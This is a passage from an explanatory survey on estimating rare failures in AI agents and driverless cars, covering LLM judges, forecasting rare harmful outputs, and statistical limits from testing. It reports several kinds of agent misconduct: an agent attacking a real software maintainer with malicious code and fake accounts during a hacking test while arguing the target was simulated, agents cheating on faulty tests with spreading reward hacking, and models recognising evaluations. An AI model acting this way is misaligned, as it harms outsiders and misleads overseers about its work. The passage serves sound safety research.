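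Having people read the 1,089 flagged runs takes much less work, but it still misses the ten failures that the judge overlooked. If a second judge's mistakes were independent of the first's, counting only the runs that both flag would leave 81 real failures and about 10 false alarms. However, two language models are likely to misread the same transcripts, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

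A judge's record on common failures is a poor guide to how it will perform on rare ones. If a third of all runs failed, 98% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Repeated sampling also magnifies the effect of false alarms. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Figures like the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore require a judge with a far lower false-alarm rate than most tests need.

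### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A company might test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive a billion from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the test prompts to the much larger number in use. For each test prompt, the method estimates the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both produced safe answers may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, so p gives the tester a miss distance, a measure of how close each prompt came to producing a failure.

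They convert each p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, predicts a nearly straight line at the top end:

ln S(ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

The constants a and b come from fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

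ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it.) Converting the score back into a probability shows that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues in the same way:

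| Prompts | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

In this example, a thousand test prompts would almost certainly produce no failure, but the tester should expect a million prompts to include one that produces a failure in about one of every 15 tries.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

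Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate and needs no judge. In a smaller test with complete sampled answers, the forecasts were right in three cases out of four about whether the worst prompt would exceed 50%. Measuring a small p with complete answers takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, drawing answers from a copy of the model that they had made unsafe by shifting its internal activity. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

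*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, which is false for several common distributions. The second is that the test prompts include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be most dangerous. If one user in a million writes in a way that no test prompt resembles, the forecast does not account for that user.

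They tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset labels as toxic, where p was the chance that an answer starts with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula cannot fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to match the forecast, penalising the difference between the line and the highest scores in a larger set of prompts. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. The training helps only with the kinds of dangerous prompts that the larger set contains.

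Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Attackers, however, adapt their prompts to what works. The experiments scored individual answers. For an agent on a 50-step task, p would be the chance that a whole run goes wrong, and each estimate would take many complete runs.

### Replaying an incident with an edited history

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well agents with internet access could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, including 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted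 malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI found that no harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the real people as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether this was an honest mistake. During long tasks, an agent's program periodically replaces the conversation so far with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. The summary works as a saved state that a tester can edit.

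They took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after all 16 insertions. It mostly stopped only after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

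Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its view. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues classed some of the arguments as clearly invalid, and all of these supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks contributes to it, but don't have the training data to check.

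A short test that asks an agent what it would do can miss what it does midway through a long task. The replays all begin just before the attack, so they don't measure how often an agent reaches that point. Multilevel splitting would estimate the overall probability of an attack by multiplying the probability of reaching that point by the probability of attacking from there. In the original runs, Mythos 5 took some kind of unsanctioned action 21% of the time.

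To see whether the behaviour was more general, the same team used Petri to generate 100 other hacking challenges, each with a clearly stated target. They recorded five stages of misconduct, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. The stages provide a rough miss distance, although some agents skipped one. These are the shares of runs that reached delivery:

| Developer | Model | Runs with attempted delivery |
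|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they stopped short for different reasons. Opus 5.5's written reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might go further in an environment where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on conversation length, so a longer test might have found more attacks.

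The other figures are harder to interpret because the models sometimes suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which is a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's later models considered this far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models attack less because they are safer or because they recognise the test.

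### Cheating that spreads between agents

The relevant history can also be someone else's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and returns the wrong answer.

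The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of the Luna agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid then varied one factor at a time. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, even though their record was empty. Among team agents whose instructions lacked that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record also cheated. The mark of approval therefore explains part of the effect, and the working example in the cheat probably explains much of the rest.

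The influence carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Clearing the conversation removed most of the influence. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

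Whether one cheat leads to another also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain starts in real teams.

A test of one agent with an empty record never shows it an accepted cheat, which was the factor that mattered most here. At these rates, overall cheating would rise from 4% to 13% if 10% of a company's agents could see an accepted cheat, and to 49% if half could. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests. Testers then have to vary the contents of the shared record along with everything else, and the agents' failures are no longer independent, because one entry can cause a thousand agents that read it to fail.

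## What a tester may conclude when no failure is found

A search can end without a failure because the system is safe or because the search looked in the wrong places, and the two results look alike. What the tester may conclude depends on how they chose the runs:

| How the tester chose the runs | What an empty result supports |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the disturbance model p(x) | An upper limit on the failure probability |
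| Every state or sequence of a mathematical model | A proof that the model cannot fail |
| A guided search | Neither, unless the method carries a guarantee of its own |

If a tester runs n independent, randomly drawn scenarios and none fails, the rule of three says that, with about 95% confidence, the probability of failure in a scenario drawn the same way is at most 3/n. A proof by model checking is stronger because it rules out even the least likely failures, but it applies only to the model of the system and its environment.

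### Why guided runs do not count as random ones

It is tempting to put the number of guided runs into the rule of three as well. The rule starts from the probability that N runs all pass, which is (1 − p)^N because every run fails with the same probability p. In a guided search, the algorithm chooses each run in the light of earlier ones. If r(i) is the chance that its choice for run i fails, the probability of a clean record is

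(1 − r(1)) · (1 − r(2)) · … · (1 − r(N))

The failure probability p does not appear. A search stuck in a harmless part of the space can have r(i) = 0 for every run, whatever p is.

Suppose the controller in the lost-readings example survives unbroken streaks of losses, but fails if it loses every second reading five times in a row. A search that scores runs by their longest streak could spend 100,000 runs on variations of long streaks, and all would pass. Applying the rule of three to those runs would put the failure probability below 3 in 100,000, but the actual probability is about 7 in 100,000.

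In the 2026 falsification competition, ForeSee never violated the pacemaker requirement in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. If it used all 15,000 simulations, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than one in 5,000. But random inputs violated the same requirement in six of ten attempts, and judging by the run counts, about one random input in 1,600 fails.

A guided search that finds no failure can still be good evidence that there is none, sometimes better than the same number of random runs. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there were one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain kind of fault, and the search finds such faults 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to about 9%. The tester can estimate the 90% by planting faults and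 counting how many the search finds, but the estimate applies to real faults only to the extent that they resemble the planted ones.

Some guided methods do carry a guarantee. The defensive mixture of Dietrich and colleagues is an example, because it directs only a share α of the runs at likely failures and draws the rest from the real distribution. For an empty result, there is a simpler limit than the general one they derived. Each run fails with probability at least (1 − α) · p, so N clean runs give, with 95% confidence,

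p ≤ 3 / ((1 − α) · N)

In the quadrotor test, α was 0.15, which would raise the limit from 3/N to 3.5/N. The tester accepts this slightly higher limit in order to concentrate some of the runs where failures seem likely. The region that the program learned for the quadrotor missed some of the failures, but the ordinary draws could still reach them, so the method also protects against a bad guess about where failures are. The tester has to fix the region before drawing the runs that count toward N, so the runs used to find the region are excluded.

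A limit calculated from a surrogate model, such as Part-X's, has no such protection.

### Measuring how much the tests have covered

When a tester has no probability model, or failures are too rare to sample, the tester can instead assess how well the tests cover the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe two measures that testers have used for this.

*Dispersion* is the greatest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. If a single disturbance, such as a constant wind speed, is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and tested at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the point furthest from any test is 0.55, so the dispersion is 0.35. Spacing the three tests evenly, at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, would reduce it to 0.17.

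*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is usually defined as the largest difference, over all intervals that start at 0, between the share of tests in the interval and the share of the space it takes up. With several disturbances, boxes replace the intervals. The interval from 0 to 0.2 contains two of the three tests but only a fifth of the space, so the star discrepancy is 0.67 − 0.2 = 0.47. For the evenly spaced tests, it is again 0.17. Adding a thousand tests near 0.1 would leave the dispersion unchanged but increase the star discrepancy.

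Dispersion can help prove that a system will not fail. Suppose the robustness score never changes faster than a rate of 10 over the full range of wind speeds. With a dispersion of 0.35, no untested wind speed can score more than 3.5 below its nearest test. If all three tests score above 3.5, the system cannot fail at any constant wind speed in the range. The proof requires a known limit on how fast the score can change, which driving software often lacks.

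Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, and a single remote gap can dominate it. Corso and colleagues therefore give an average version. The tester lays a grid with spacing δ over the space and measures the distance d(j) from each of its n grid points to the nearest test, counting any distance above δ as δ:

coverage = 1 − (1/δ) · (1/n) · Σ min(d(j), δ)

Coverage depends on the grid spacing, so a coverage figure reported without it is nearly meaningless. The three tests at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have a coverage of 48% with grid points every 0.25, and 67% with grid points every 0.5.

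### Why full coverage is out of reach

At a spacing of 0.1, each disturbance needs ten values, so testing every combination of d disturbances takes 10^d tests. For ten disturbances, that is ten billion tests, which would take a thousand processors about four months at one second per test. For 20 disturbances, the same processors would need about three billion years to run all 10^20 tests. About a million tests are enough to cover only two values for each of 20 disturbances.

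Even a complete grid leaves large gaps. If every cell has a test at its centre, the corners of the cell are 0.05 · √d from that test, where d is the number of dimensions. The crosswalk test has 600 numbers, so d is 600 and the distance is 1.2, more than the whole range of any one disturbance.

Testers therefore often measure the coverage of *states*. At any moment, about six numbers matter in the crosswalk scene with one pedestrian: the pedestrian's position and speed in two directions, and the car's position and speed. Ten values for each give a million cells, however long the test lasts, and a single run passes through many of them. But state coverage is a weaker measure, because reaching a situation once doesn't test everything that could follow from it, and driving software with a memory may respond differently the next time.

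Many of the million cells may also be impossible to reach, because the disturbances have limited influence. If only 30% are reachable, coverage can never exceed 30%, and a tester who waits for 90% will never stop. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy that watches the growth of coverage instead:

growth = increase in coverage / number of added tests

Testing stops when the rate of finding new states falls below a chosen threshold. The rate also falls when the search is stuck, so a tester can't tell from the rate alone whether the search has run out of reachable states.

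This can easily happen with random testing in the lost-readings example, where a state is the current number of losses in a row. Random testing takes about 650 runs on average to reach four losses in a row, and about 6,900 to reach five, which is the failure. Suppose the tester stops after 1,000 runs without a new state. Once the runs have reached four in a row, the next 1,000 contain no failure 87% of the time, so the tester will usually stop before finding it.

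### When the disturbance model is wrong

A statistical limit applies to the disturbance model, and real operation may differ from it. In the lost-readings example, small errors in the loss rate have large effects:

| Real pattern of losses | Failure probability | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% lost, independently | 0.0000048 | 1/30 |
| 10% lost, independently (the model) | 0.000145 | 1 |
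| 15% lost, independently | 0.00104 | 7 times |
| 20% lost, independently | 0.0042 | 29 times |
| 10% lost, with half of all losses followed by another | 0.053 | 360 times |

A failure needs five losses in a row, so doubling the loss rate multiplies the probability of each such streak by 2^5 = 32. The overall probability of failure rises by a factor of 29 because the reading before the streak is slightly less likely to arrive. An error in the estimated probability of an unlikely event matters more when a failure needs several such events.

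In the last row, the loss rate is right but the assumption that losses are independent is wrong. Real losses often come in bursts because they share a cause, such as a loose cable or a tunnel. A tester who checked only that one reading in ten goes missing would not notice the error in the model.

More simulation does not help, because the uncertainty is about how often readings are lost in the real world. If an engineer has recorded 100 real readings and ten are missing, the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, even if losses are independent. The failure probability at the upper end is about 500 times that at the lower end. A million simulated runs at exactly 10% would give a precise figure that does not reflect this uncertainty, so it is more honest to repeat the calculation for a range of loss rates.

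Continuous disturbances behave the same way. If the true standard deviation of a sensor error is a quarter larger than the model assumes, an error that the model puts at five standard deviations is about 110 times as likely as the model predicts.

Falsification and proof do not use the probabilities of disturbances, so errors in those probabilities do not affect their results. Both still depend on which disturbances the tester allows. For example, a proof that no gust below 20 metres per second causes a crash does not cover stronger gusts.

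### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality, and it can be unable to produce some that would. False failures waste engineers' time, but engineers can investigate them. Real failures that the simulator cannot produce leave no evidence in the test results, so a tester who finds no failures may be falsely reassured.

In their cruise-control test, in which one car follows another, Dietrich and colleagues deliberately simulated weaker braking than their safety formula assumed. They took a set of starting speeds and distances from which the formula shows that the following car can always stop in time if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated a car that brakes at only 3, which is typical of motorway driving. From 30 metres per second, a car stops in 56 metres at the higher rate and 150 metres at the lower. Some of the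 starting conditions that are safe at the higher rate led to a collision at the lower one.

Engineers can check a simulated failure by repeating it on a test track with dummies for the pedestrians and other cars. This reveals false alarms, but to find failures that the simulator cannot produce, they also have to repeat runs that passed. If 30 randomly chosen passes all pass on the track too, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of simulated passes would fail there. That is a useful check on a new simulator, but far too coarse for a system that should fail at most once in a million runs.

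Professional car testers have seen both kinds of error. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented test methods from 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at an unnamed, long-established carmaker. One method searches in simulation for a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt that makes driving software behave dangerously. The practitioners considered it highly relevant because they had seen a similar problem in practice, where the colour of clothing could make a perception system miss part or all of a pedestrian. They were more doubtful about a method that changes individual pixels in camera images, because a real camera might never record such an image.

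### What the practitioners asked for

The researchers began by asking what the company found hard. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the system's architecture affect the way to test it? | 4.4 |
| How can one argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.4 |
| How can one show that a simulation is credible? | 4.2 |
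| How should testers handle the infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.2 |
| Which coverage measures can testers use? | 3.2 |

An *end-to-end* system uses one trained model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without separate modules for perception and planning. This makes some of the reductions described earlier harder to apply. For example, without a separate perception module, a tester cannot replace perception with its best and worst cases.

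Five people at one company are too few for the exact order of their ratings to mean much, but they rated the credibility of the simulation and how to argue that testing is complete as greater concerns than the number of scenarios. A faster search would not resolve either of those concerns.

Song and colleagues then searched for research on the two highest-rated questions. They selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses completeness. Its method collects real examples of a manoeuvre such as a lane change, models how speeds and distances vary together in those examples, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found this close to their own work, but they still did not know what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, or what it would prove about safety.

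The practitioners said they already use methods from the research, such as subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo, and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as the key limitation. They complained that even simple traffic situations need many parameters, while studies often leave unclear which parameters they vary and how they deal with the growth in combinations. Much of the field deserves this criticism. A method that works with two cars and five parameters may stop working when an engineer adds the weather, the road layout and three more drivers.

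Other obstacles were practical. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its tools can't freely modify, and its infrastructure doesn't yet support varying scenarios on a large scale. The practitioners also found some scenarios generated by learned adversaries unrealistic or hard to interpret. They were more interested in a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, such as a merge that leaves just enough room to brake, and tests whether the car handles it. A failure in such a test is informative because the car could have avoided it.

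### What the rules require

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety processes, carry out credible testing, and provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service.

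The manufacturer must use credible testing and structured evidence to argue that the system is safe. A search that finds no failures can be part of that argument, but the manufacturer has to explain why the search would have found the failures that matter. Monitoring the system in service can also reveal failures that neither the disturbance model nor the simulator contained.

China has also drafted a binding national standard, which was awaiting approval in June. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft introduces standardised test scenarios. A common set makes manufacturers easier to compare. But passing a fixed list of tests does not by itself put a statistical limit on the failure rate, because the list is not a random sample of real traffic and companies can tune their software to tests they know in advance.

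### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, including after a software fix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 events. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

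Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software to recognise such zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them. It began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight events in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The incidents that led to California's freeway ban happened on November 5 and 6. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

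The cause of the later events is not public. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) quotes no explanation beyond "unusual circumstances", and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The fix may not have removed the original fault, or a different fault may have had a similar effect. These accounts also do not identify which closures Waymo had simulated before it returned to the freeways, so the case is not evidence that any particular test method failed.

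The 13 events of the spring happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software met the same closures. They are not 13 independent trials, and the miles between them are not independent evidence of safety either. A car that drives a million miles without meeting a closed lane gives no evidence of how it handles one. Even a summer without incidents would have been evidence that the fix worked only to the extent that the cars had met comparable closures.

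What a tester may conclude depends as much on the choice of requirement. None of the autumn's closed-lane events involved a reported collision, so a simulation that counted only collisions as failures could have passed all of them.

A similar question has come up about school buses. Claims Journal reports that the regulator is examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. For both problems, the most useful tests are variations on the situations that led to the failures, because a fix can work on the recorded cases and still fail on similar ones.

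California's ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective actions are effective. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the DMV as saying that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV's published statement does not specify how many tests or miles would be enough.
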